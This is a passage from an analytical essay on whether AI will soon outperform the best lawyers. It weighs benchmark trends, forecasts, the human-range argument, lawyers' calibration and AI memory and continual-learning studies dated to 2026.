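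The weaknesses Mollick found were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering 35 major works, and checks found no major mistakes. But its first version of the course was joyless, and its second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself. It also wrote a research paper on company registration fees that Mollick thought was better than the work of a typical second-year doctoral student. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing.

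A lawyer will recognise that failure. An opinion that deals correctly with forty points but doesn't tell the client which two matter is bad advice, yet it would score highly on a rubric that marks each point separately. But a senior associate can send such a draft back with comments, as Mollick did with the course, though it may take several rounds to fix. This jaggedness weakens the claim that AI will replace lawyers far more than the claim that a lawyer using AI will do better work than one without it.

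AI's rate of improvement has also become harder to judge, because researchers replace their tests once models master them. In *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark describes this happening to OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate ordinary computer programs. The best scores on the original rose from about 30 per cent in July 2025 to about 75 per cent a year later. Tasks in its successor take a person about 1.6 hours instead of two minutes, and the best model completed 20.6 per cent of them.

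A reader who saw only the latest score at each date would think that AI had got worse. Sceptics who cite low scores on the newest test are citing tasks that researchers chose partly because models fail them. But replacing tests also weakens the case for a smooth trend. METR's 27-hour figure comes from new tasks, and METR had warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones. Each time a test changes, researchers must judge how to join the old results to the new. This will get harder as tasks get longer, since timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year.

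### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's ability, but an episode from 2026 suggests that one surprising model is a poor reason to discard a forecast based on several years of data. Early that year, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after the release of the previous leader, and Cotra responded with an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, METR's best figure was 27 hours, close to the original median, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

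The World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* describes a 2018 contest that LawGeex, a legal technology company, set up between its own software and 20 experienced lawyers. Both sides looked for risks in five non-disclosure agreements. The software scored 94 per cent, equal to the best lawyer, while the lawyers averaged 85 per cent and the weakest scored 67. The software took 26 seconds, and the lawyers took 92 minutes on average.

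Someone could have made the five-step argument from that result in 2018. The software had passed the average lawyer, the best lawyer did no better than the software, and the software would keep improving. Eight years later the conclusion has not come true. The contest measured one task on one standard kind of contract, where a score of 94 per cent leaves little room for improvement, and getting better at that task brought the software no closer to writing a brief. The argument is considerably stronger now because the same model reviews contracts, researches case law and writes memos. But it still needs evidence that progress on the measured task will spread to the rest of the job, which is the assumption that failed in 2018.

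The Forum also quoted a McKinsey estimate that 23 per cent of legal work could be automated. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that 44 per cent of US legal tasks were exposed to automation by AI, among the highest shares of any occupation. These are estimates of what technology could take over. They include no date or prediction that employers will use it, so the continued employment of lawyers does not refute them, and a high figure is weak evidence that lawyers will soon lose their work, even if it is right about the tasks.

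### Current forecasts and their spread

Few forecasts are about law specifically, and most of those come from executives such as Suleyman, who predicted that AI would automate most of lawyers' tasks no later than 2027. Forecasts about professional work in general are spread over more than a decade. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years to AGI, or around the beginning of 2029. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected it to take much longer, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI on several of his own work tasks. It failed them all, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

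The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The forecasts differ partly because these people are predicting different events. Patel and Erdil might both be right, since AI could match the best experts by 2030 and full automation could still take until 2040. The five-step argument needs only AI that does legal work better than lawyers, which should come earlier than the automation of everything. Evidence from software, freelance work and law suggests that continued rapid improvement over the next two years is much more likely than a halt. The date when AI will overtake the best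 lawyers is less certain. Projections already range from 2028 to 2034, depending on the pace of improvement and the reliability required, and they don't account for how much better the best lawyers are than juniors.

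## How far the best lawyers are above juniors

To predict when AI will outpace all lawyers, a forecaster needs to know both how fast AI will improve at law and how far ahead of juniors the best lawyers are. Premise 3 is that this distance, *B* − *J* in the formula, is small. People who accept the premise usually argue from human ability in general, because researchers have rarely measured the distance in law.

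### The village idiot and Einstein

The general argument is that the human range, the distance in ability between a novice and the best human in a field, is narrow compared with the range of possible ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes it in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, he argues, the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side, and the scale continues far beyond them. They seem to be at opposite ends because people deal socially only with other people. His evidence is that the two men's brains have the same parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both far more.

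According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence.

A first-year associate and a KC are much closer in ability than the village idiot and Einstein, so if the argument works at all, it should work for lawyers. But premise 3 could be false even if Bostrom's comparison is correct. He compares the range of human ability with the range of possible ability above it, and the human range could be tiny by that standard and still take AI decades to cross. For AI to overtake all lawyers soon, the range has to be small compared with a year of AI progress.

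When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". In his essay, Yudkowsky answers by imagining minds far beyond Einstein's, such as a computer the size of a planet, and admits that this is generalising from fiction.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, gives a more careful reply in *The range of human intelligence*. Nearly identical designs can perform very differently. Runners' bodies are built alike, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. At the extreme, a brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one. The most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is wide compared with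 the range of intelligence below it, but that this reveals little about the pace of AI. People would vary a good deal whether minds were easy or hard to improve, just as breaking a random part makes a machine worse without showing how to make it better. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's anatomical argument, so neither side can settle the question by comparing people with each other.

### How long AI took to cross the human range elsewhere

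AI Impacts has compiled more direct evidence from several tasks in which AI has already crossed all or part of the human range.

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Near the champion's level, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 |
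| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 |
| Recognising images | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level | Above the best human, 2011 | 2 to 3 |

Some of the finishing dates are matters of judgement. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing in 2006, because winning one match does not make a program the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, against Kasparov's 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the year in which AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies on a match in which the program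 Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill.

The times differ partly because the best humans are much better at some tasks than at others. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that a popular game like StarCraft, in which players command armies in real time, produces extremely talented players. Hardly anyone sorts photographs competitively. For the image test, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used the better of two practised annotators as its best human, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. If millions of people had trained for the task since childhood, the best of them would probably have set a harder target. Law is closer to chess, since many able people compete for decades to be among the best.

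The rules of the contest also affect the result. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading StarCraft professional in 2018, but according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), it compares less favourably with people if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than they can.

Diabetic eye disease, which doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye, is the most troubling case for premise 3. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but the dates given there run from the first program in 1996 to a Google system in 2016. The 1996 program already caught more cases than the average specialist, 88 per cent against 82, but it wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of healthy eyes, while specialists flagged only 5 per cent. Software therefore started close behind the experts,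 and ahead of them on one measure, yet still took two decades to match them on both. The version of GPT-4 that matched junior lawyers at contract review was also more prone to false alarms.

However, the years in the table depend on the pace of progress as well as the width of the human range. They equal the width divided by the pace, (*B* − *J*) / *r*, and the pace was often slow. Chess programs climbed from a rating of about 800 to 2902 in 49 years, or 43 points a year. A junior associate is not a beginner, so a fairer starting point might be 2200, roughly where professional chess begins. The remaining 700 points would take 16 years at the same average pace.

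Chess programs did not slow down when they passed the best humans. Their top rating rose by about 47 points a year from 2006, reaching 3558 by July 2020. One reason to expect AI to stall near the level of the best lawyers comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Brundage, who thought AI might one day hit a wall of growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. Chess is evidence against this, because any such wall in chess is well above the world champion's level. But most of the well-documented cases of AI passing the best humans are in board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and a legal problem has no fixed rules that let a program play itself millions of times.

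### The spread among contracts professors

No comparable record exists for law, partly because so few tests include juniors. The same problem arises in other fields. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to time more crossings but turned mainly to other questions, partly because researchers test some programs only against experts. Salinas and colleagues tested contracts professors, whose win rates against AI answers ranged from 2.96 to 51.15 per cent, which gives some idea of how widely lawyers differ.

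The formula behind chess ratings turns these win rates into distances. If one side wins a share *p* of its contests, its lead in rating points is

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This puts the strongest professor 8 points above the AI systems and the weakest 606 points below them. With a gap of about 614 points, judges would prefer the strongest professor's answer to the weakest's about 97 per cent of the time.

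At the pace of the old chess programs, AI would take 14 years to climb 614 points. It has recently improved much faster on professional work, with the best GDPval score rising from 47.6 to 84.9 per cent in about seven months. By the same formula, that is a gain of 317 points, and at that rate 614 points would take 14 months. This calculation is crude, because a point on a 90-word answer may not equal a point on a task that takes seven hours. But it shows that AI can soon cross even a wide human range. Whether that takes a year or a decade depends far more on premise 2 than on how good the best lawyers are.

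On short answers about settled law, AI may already have covered most of the distance between junior lawyers and the best ones. In 2022 GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. By August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was about level with the best of the professors it was compared with. The tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI covered the distance in about three years, which is closer to the time it took in image recognition than in chess.

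Some of the spread among the professors, who all had the same job, must be luck, because each answered only ten questions. Differences in style are unlikely to explain all of it, since the rate at which judges flagged answers as harmful to students ranged from 1 per cent for one professor to nearly 40 per cent for another. The 20 experienced lawyers in LawGeex's 2018 contest also varied, scoring from 67 to 94 per cent. If lawyers of similar standing differ this much, the best juniors probably do some tasks better than the weakest partners, and the average gap between ranks may be smaller than the gaps within them.

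The best lawyers might still notice faults in AI's work that others miss, in which case a panel of ordinary experts would overrate it. Salinas and colleagues tested this by checking whether professors who wrote better answers were more willing to choose a human answer over an AI one. They found no significant trend. With only 16 judges, they could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one.

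### Whether experience improves lawyers' judgement

Clients pay partners more than juniors largely for their judgement, and one easily checked part of judgement is how well lawyers predict the outcomes of their own cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) studied 481 American litigators with up to 45 years in practice. Each chose a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, stated the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and gave the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned again after the trial date to learn the outcome.

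The lawyers put their chances of success at 64 per cent on average but succeeded in 57 per cent of cases. More experienced lawyers were no better at estimating their chances.

| Years in practice | Lawyers | Average confidence | Achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 220 | 65% | 56.8% |
| More than 10 | 231 | 63% | 55.4% |

The lawyers' errors were larger at the extremes than the average of seven points. The least confident lawyers gave themselves a 27 per cent chance on average and succeeded 48 per cent of the time. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, those who were 86 to 100 per cent confident succeeded only 70 per cent of the time. Between these two groups, confidence rose by some 60 points but success rose by only 22. The lawyers had some ability to tell which cases would succeed, but much less than they thought.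 Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail did not reduce their overconfidence.

One explanation for the lack of improvement is that lawyers misremember their predictions. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked lawyers whether they had met their goals, without reminding them what the goals were, 66 per cent said yes. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. A lawyer who remembers a disappointing settlement as a success will learn little from it. Lawyers also have to appear confident to win and keep clients, and may come to believe their own assurances.

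Partners may still have better judgement than juniors despite this result. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers may take on more complex and ambiguous cases, so equal accuracy would indicate greater skill. The group with ten years' experience or less also included many lawyers well past the junior stage. The study tested calibration, which is whether things happen as often as the forecaster says they will. It did not test whether senior lawyers win more than a junior would have won in the same case. Each lawyer chose their own goal, so a more ambitious lawyer could do better for clients and still miss the goal more often.

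Specialisation may matter more than years of practice. In an earlier Dutch study that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues describe, criminal lawyers who handled more cases a year in a particular field were better calibrated than general practitioners, while years of practice again made no difference. This affects premise 3 because the best lawyer on a given problem is usually a specialist. AI could overtake the average partner at forecasting soon after it overtakes juniors and still forecast less well than specialists.

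Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) expected experienced lawyers to doubt the finding because they believe they know a good case when they see one. But other studies also suggest that legal expertise can be narrow. In the 2026 contract experiment *Generative Gap Filling*, lay readers beat lawyers on part of the test, and in the 2024 contract-review study, senior lawyers agreed with each other less than juniors did. None of these studies follows lawyers through their careers or compares how novices and experts reason through the same problem. They cast doubt on the idea that every skill improves with seniority, but some skills may still improve a great deal.

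### A partner does different work

The main objection to premise 3 is that senior lawyers need different abilities from juniors, not just more of the same one. A junior finds the cases on a point of law, while a partner decides whether the point is worth arguing, negotiates with the other side, advises a client who must act before the facts are clear, and brings in the next client. Learning to write a junior's memo perfectly may bring an AI no closer to doing the partner's work.

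In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a general argument that supports this objection. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that measuring it with a single number requires an arbitrary choice about how much each kind counts. Suppose an AI scores 90 for research and 40 for negotiation, while a partner scores 70 and 80. If research counts for 70 per cent of the total, the AI wins by 75 to 73. If the two skills count equally, the same scores put the partner ahead by 75 to 65.

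Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss IQ tests, on which language models can beat the average person. In people, a high score may go with other abilities that the test leaves out, but there is no reason to assume that the same abilities go together in an AI. Law firms rely on a similar link when they promote associates. A first-year who writes excellent memos has probably also noticed what the client is worried about, so the firm can expect a good senior associate in a few years. The memo is evidence of those other abilities only because a person wrote it, so an identical memo from an AI is much weaker evidence that the AI could do a partner's job.

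Defenders of the human-range argument can accept most of this. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that intelligence is complicated but that humans still far surpass chimpanzees. A similar gap could eventually open between AI and people, even if no single number described it. But progress at juniors' tasks is a poor guide to when AI will negotiate better than a partner, just as nobody could have predicted the date of the first moon landing from human ancestors' progress at making tools.

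Much of a partner's work, like a junior's, consists of written or spoken tasks that researchers can test separately. Negotiators exchange offers and drafts, and clients receive strategic advice in letters or conversations. If AI does well on tests of these tasks, nobody needs to infer its ability from how well it writes juniors' memos. The gap between juniors and partners may also be small on some of these tasks, as the forecasting study suggests.

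### Advising a client whether to settle

Whether to accept a settlement offer is a typical partner's question, and the partner's forecast is central to the answer. Suppose a company is suing for $1 million, and going to trial would cost it another $100,000 that it cannot recover. If *p* is its chance of winning, *V* the amount at stake and *c* the remaining cost, then a client who cares only about the average result should accept any offer *S* for which

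*S* > *pV* − *c*

The defendant offers $500,000. To illustrate with the averages from the litigators' study, a lawyer who puts the chance of winning at 64 per cent values the trial at $540,000 and advises the client to refuse. If the true chance is 57 per cent, the trial is worth $470,000, and refusing the offer costs the client $30,000 on average.

Researchers could test this part of the advice by giving the same case files to juniors, partners and an AI before the outcome is known, then comparing their forecasts with the results. They already test AI on predicting court decisions. The scoring would have to reward more than calibration, because an AI that answered "57 per cent" to every case in the litigators' study would have been perfectly calibrated on average but would not have helped any particular client. It would also have to account for cases that end without a verdict, as most do.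 In the study, 59 per cent settled and only 31 per cent went to trial.

AI may have an advantage here that has little to do with legal skill. In experiments, people assigned at random to one side of a dispute tend to overestimate that side's chances. Lawyers also have a paying client to please, and they cannot easily ignore which side that client is on. A firm can ask an AI to assess the same file separately for the claimant, for the defendant and for neither, and compare the results.

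The formula leaves out what the client wants. A company that will run out of money in March may be wise to accept $400,000 now, and one that expects fifty similar claims may be wise to refuse $600,000. Researchers can test whether an adviser discovers such facts, for example by having an actor play a client who mentions being short of money only if asked. Juniors might well fail such a test, so it could reveal a real difference in skill between them and partners, and show whether AI performs as well as the partners.

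A partner who has advised a company for ten years and sat through its last two disputes may already know things a junior would have to ask about. This lead over the junior can be very large, but it comes mostly from knowing the client, so a KC who had just been brought in would lack it too.

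## Memory and context as an advantage over human lawyers

Premise 4 implies that AI will eventually overtake even a partner who has known a client for years, because it can hold more information than a person, take it in faster and share it among any number of copies. Todd Itami, who directs AI work at the law firm Covington & Burling, made the boldest version of this claim in *An Unrestrained, Bright-Eyed View Of Legal AI's Future* (2025). He predicted that legal research systems would outperform the best lawyers who don't use AI, "if only because of the sheer scope of context". He warned that the article was not a balanced analysis, and it contains no measurements. Researchers have since tested several parts of the claim, with mixed results.

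### Where an AI system holds information

An AI system can hold information in four places, each with a rough equivalent in a lawyer's working life.

| Place | What it might hold in a lease dispute | When it changes | A lawyer's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The general law of leases | When the developer trains the model again | Legal education and years of practice |
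| Context window | The lease and the letters now under discussion | Throughout a session, and it empties afterwards | The papers on the desk |
| Retrieval | Recent judgments and the firm's old advice | When somebody adds a document to the store | A law library and the firm's files |
| Notes between sessions | A reminder that the landlord's agent ignores emails | When the agent or a user edits them | File notes, and memory of the matter |

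A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model knows before anyone gives it a document, and they stay fixed while people use it. If a developer kept adjusting them on new material, the model could lose some of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights also make a model predictable. In *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM AI architect Gabe Goodhart said that users trust a model because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

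A junior lawyer who spends March on a lease dispute will be slightly better at lease disputes in April, without anyone having decided what to save, because a lawyer's memory isn't split into separate stores as an AI system's is. An AI system's weights retain nothing from the context window unless the developer trains on it, so any lasting improvement between one model and the next has to come from stored documents and notes.

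### Breadth, speed and copies

A model's weights already contain more knowledge than any lawyer could learn. In an interview published by Patel (2026), Amodei said that a trained model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronics, and that such breadth alone might make models better at everything. In law, breadth matters most when a problem spans several areas of law. A tax lawyer reading a merger agreement may miss a point of employment law that a model would recognise. Itami expects future systems to resemble an excellent lawyer with a doctorate in every technical subject the case touches.

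AI also reads much faster. Developers measure a model's context window in tokens, which are fragments of words. Four tokens make roughly three English words, so a window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 1,500 single-spaced pages. In double-spaced court transcript, that is 3,000 pages. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it all, while a model needs minutes.

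Real cases can be much larger than that. Gary Wingens, chair of the firm Lowenstein Sandler, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *AI Won’t Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* (2026) that the firm's litigators use AI to search hundreds of deposition transcripts, which record witnesses' sworn evidence before trial. A set of 300 transcripts, each with 200 pages of 250 words, would contain 15 million words, or 20 million tokens. It would fill a million-token window 20 times and take one person 1,000 hours to read, about half a working year.

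Smaller disputes fit in a model's context window. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates Chinese civil litigation, with AI agents playing the clients, lawyers and judges. A complete case, from the first consultation to the appeal, takes about 500,000 tokens on average.

As Patel put it to Amodei, a firm can hire as many copies as it likes of a model it has already vetted, which it cannot do with an excellent associate. If 20 copies each read 15 transcripts, they can hold all 300 in context at once between them.

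Copies are much less useful for checking one another, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models do this. *Generative Gap Filling* tested six models on 119 recent commercial contracts in one part of the hidden-term experiment, and all six gave the wrong answer on the same five contracts. If each model had independently been wrong a tenth of the time, all six would have missed a given contract about once in a million. The five hidden terms reversed the usual market or legal position, so a lawyer might well have guessed wrong too. But clients pay lawyers partly to notice unusual terms, and comparing one model's answer with the other five would not have exposed these errors.

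### How accuracy falls as the context grows

A model can use a document poorly even when it fits in the context window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, first with 32,000 tokens of context (about 50 pages) and then with 128,000 (about 190). The median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented more answers about people or things missing from the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of such answers rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent. One model's accuracy did not decline, so longer contexts need not reduce accuracy.

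The position of a fact in the text also matters. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model called Jev all did worst when the sentence that settled the question was near the middle of the text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) applies an earlier finding of this kind to people who represent themselves, who tend to bury important facts in a long narrative. For example, a tenant might mention the date the landlord received notice halfway through the story of the tenancy, where a model is most likely to overlook it.

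How well models handle long contexts depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on contexts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time with 8,000 tokens of material, but average accuracy across models dropped quickly as the material grew. At longer lengths, the best models were two to three times as accurate as the open-source ones, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

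The evidence from legal documents is thin. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) found no legal datasets that test whether a document supports a given statement using documents longer than about 12,000 tokens, or 18 pages. *Generative Gap Filling* found no relation between a contract's length and the models' accuracy, which is encouraging for work on one contract at a time. *Interfaze* (2026) reports Hron's finding that giving a model entire filings sometimes worked better on legal questions than retrieving short extracts, but that performance still dropped on very long documents with scattered evidence.

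The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than those in these studies. Still, good results on an 18-page contract are weak evidence that a model can handle a 3,000-page trial record.

Splitting the material among copies avoids some of the problem, since each copy has less to read. This works for a search, such as finding every mention of a particular meeting, but less well for spotting a contradiction between two witnesses when neither statement looks important alone. Comparing every pair among 300 transcripts would take 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 comparisons. AI could do that and no team of lawyers would attempt it, but each comparison would involve about 133,000 tokens, which is long enough for accuracy to suffer.

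Itami's argument also depends on AI not tiring. A model does not get sleepy, but if its accuracy falls as a session gets longer, its supervisor has much the same problem as with a tired lawyer. Starting a new session fixes this immediately but loses the context built up in the old one.

### Finding the law and remembering it

Much of a model's apparent advantage in breadth depends on looking things up. Drozdov and colleagues repeated their legal research test without tools, so each model had to answer in one attempt from what it had learned in training.

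| Model | Complete answers without tools | Complete answers with tools | Credit without tools | Credit with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7% | 42.9% | 63.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 40.0% | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.5% | 20.8% | 60.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2% | 12.6% | 42.6% | 68.0% |

Across all 13 models, the share of complete answers fell by 22.5 points on average. Even GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest model with tools, beat Claude Opus 4.8 without them. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were nearly level without tools, but with tools Opus 4.8 completed twice as many answers. This suggests that its lead came mainly from finding authorities and reading them well.

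The fall from 42.9 to 8.7 per cent makes the models seem to remember less law than they do, because an answer failed if it contained a bad link, and a model that cannot search has to recall web addresses from memory. The credit columns are probably a fairer guide. Opus 4.8 earned 63 per cent of the credit unaided, so it recalled most of the points in a typical answer but rarely all of them.

This weakens the argument from breadth, because lawyers have databases too. A lawyer does not need to remember every case on finance leases, only to suspect that a special rule exists and know where to look. AI's remaining advantages are that it may flag a possible special rule in fields the lawyer never studied and can read forty cases in the time a lawyer takes to read one.

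### What notes add to a legal agent

Several groups have tried to give agents something like experience. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal agent that writes a short note after each case about which searches and actions worked. In later cases, it retrieves the notes most similar to the current situation and rewrites them to suit the new facts. When the store is full, it merges the two most similar notes. The agent also checks its actions against a list of duties for its role, such as clarifying missing facts before drafting.

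Removing the memory lowered the average score by 17.5 points on one set of simulated Chinese legal tasks and by 13.0 on another, which used the *LEGALWORLD* simulation. These are large effects, but Chen and colleagues tested only small open models, with at most 32 billion weights. A stronger model might already know much of what the notes contain and so gain less from them.

One example shows why remembering the facts is not enough. An agent represented a client who had won 80,000 yuan at trial but lost a separate claim for shipping losses. On appeal, it was supposed to defend the award, but it argued that the court had been right to reject its client's shipping claim. With the memory added, the agent recovered evidence about the payment from earlier in the case but still made the same argument. It used the evidence for its client only when it also had the role checks. A junior lawyer who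 forgot the evidence would still be unlikely to argue against the client.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that AI systems do not improve with practice as a new employee does. Patel (2025) made this argument in June, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript, and found no way to make them better. His human editors had improved by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience. A model could pick up some of this within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended.

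Patel compared the use of written instructions to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. Each student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the instrument, however good the notes become. Summaries also leave things out. Patel described a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement because its summary omitted the reason for it. A legal agent could similarly remove an odd-looking clause that the client had fought for.

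If AI progress stopped in 2025, he argued, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even though models could do many of the subtasks. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. (He now expects AI to match human experts sooner than he did then.)

But Patel's argument supports premise 4 in the longer run. On this view, copying a model adds little until models can learn on the job. It would then add a great deal, because copies working in different offices could combine what they learn, and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might soon become superintelligent without any further advance in its design.

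Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on the essay, thought that human and machine learning differ only in degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving on both counts. That gap is hard to close in law because lawyers also misjudge their own results, as the study of litigators found.

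### Amodei's reply

In the February interview, Amodei replied to Patel that learning within the context window is a weaker and more short-term version of learning on the job, and that a million tokens "can be days of human learning". He thought this, combined with the breadth that comes from training, might be enough for AI to surpass experts without any new method. He cited coding as evidence, saying he hears few complaints that Anthropic's coding agent lacks a year's experience at the company using it, because the agent can read the company's code at the start of each task.

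Patel replied that code is unusual because a software project already contains a written record of most of what a newcomer must learn. Law falls between code and most other work. Statutes, judgments, contracts and letters are all in writing, and a junior who joins a case starts by reading the file. But while the file records what the client signed, it often doesn't record the client's reasons for signing.

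A million-token window is also too small to hold six months of full-time reading, which at the speed used earlier is about 1,000 hours, or 20 million tokens. Amodei regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem of training models on longer material and finding the computer memory to run them. A shorter window might also be enough, since much of what anyone reads in six months is not worth keeping. But then something has to choose what to keep, and Patel's complaint about summaries applies again.

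In his later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel conceded that six months of experience might one day fit in the context window. He still thought it wasteful to leave that experience there, and compared current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. The models are used in thousands of organisations and are exposed to how each one operates, but hardly any of this improves their answers elsewhere.

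### Continual learning by the end of 2026

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In December 2025, Patel expected developers to release something they call continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

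The best direct measurement comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026), which tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, none of them law. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false, much as a new ruling can make a lawyer's old notes unsafe to rely on.

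Each system also did every problem without access to its earlier experience. If *E* is the average score with experience, *F* the score from a fresh start and *M* the maximum, the gain from experience is

*G* = (*E* − *F*) / (*M* − *F*)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has captured a quarter of the possible improvement. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, captured 25.4 per cent using the simplest method, keeping the whole history in its context window. The same model captured 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead, and the most expensive memory system, which used GPT-5.4, captured 8.6 per cent. Asawa and colleagues found that stored experience often made results worse, because agents drew general rules from a few cases or kept relying on early conclusions after feedback showed they were wrong.

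This result supports Amodei's view that some learning can happen in the context window, and Patel's view that summaries are a poor substitute for learning. But it doesn't fully support either view. The sequences have only tens of problems, so the full history usually fits in the window, whereas a year of legal practice would not. There is also no human score for comparison, and a new employee would not capture all of the possible improvement either.

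*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to legal work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments in 12 professional fields, including law and public service. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and an agent must satisfy every criterion to move on. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's agent software, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the sequences, even with feedback and a second attempt. It passed the first assignment in 86 per cent of sequences. It reached the fifth assignment in 40 sequences and passed it in 28 of them, or 70 per cent.

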